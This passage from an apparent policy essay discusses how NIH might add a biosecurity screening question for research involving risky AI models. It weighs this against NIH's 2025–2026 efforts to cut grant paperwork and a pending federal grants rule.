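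Bloomfield and colleagues want governments to harmonise their rules so that developers don't seek out the loosest ones. But they want the leading countries to adopt effective evaluations first, even if that makes the rules somewhat less uniform. For funders, a shared screening question would be an easy start, and NIH could borrow some wording from UKRI or the European Commission.

### Is this a good time to ask?

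NIH is trying to cut paperwork, and a new question would work against that. In December 2025 it stopped accepting letters of intent, which some applicants had sent to say they planned to apply. NIH's *Updated Application Policies* (2025) also removed a requirement that had applied to unsolicited applications seeking $500,000 or more. On 15 October 2026 NIH asked the public how to reduce the burden of applying for and managing grants. *NIH Wants to Cut Grant Paperwork* (Howard, 2026) gave the deadline for comments as 1 December, while The Academy gave 8 December.

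Respondents can also use the request to propose exchanges. Howard, a grants consultant, advises them to name a specific burden and suggest an alternative that still serves the requirement's purpose. For example, a university could support NIH's idea of collecting DMS Plans later, and only from applicants likely to be funded, and suggest using a little of the time saved for a screening question. NIH could also add the question to the attestation that the July 2026 policy requires, since agencies already have to rewrite their award terms for that policy.

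NIH's interest in openness could help or hinder the heavier conditions. In its *Request for Information on Measuring and Rewarding Scientific Impact* (2026), NIH looked for ways to reward researchers who share data, software and models. NIH could avoid penalising scientists who restrict a risky model by giving a well-run hosted model the same credit as published weights.

The White House budget office's proposed rule on federal grants is a larger uncertainty. According to The Academy, the proposal drew more than 500,000 comments, and nearly 2,000 organisations have signed a letter asking Congress to block it permanently. The current block lasts only until 11 December 2026. Any biosecurity condition from a federal agency would have to fit whatever general rules are adopted, so NIH may not want to write a complicated one before those rules are settled. A pilot of the screening question in a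 few calls for applications would be easier to revise if the rules changed.
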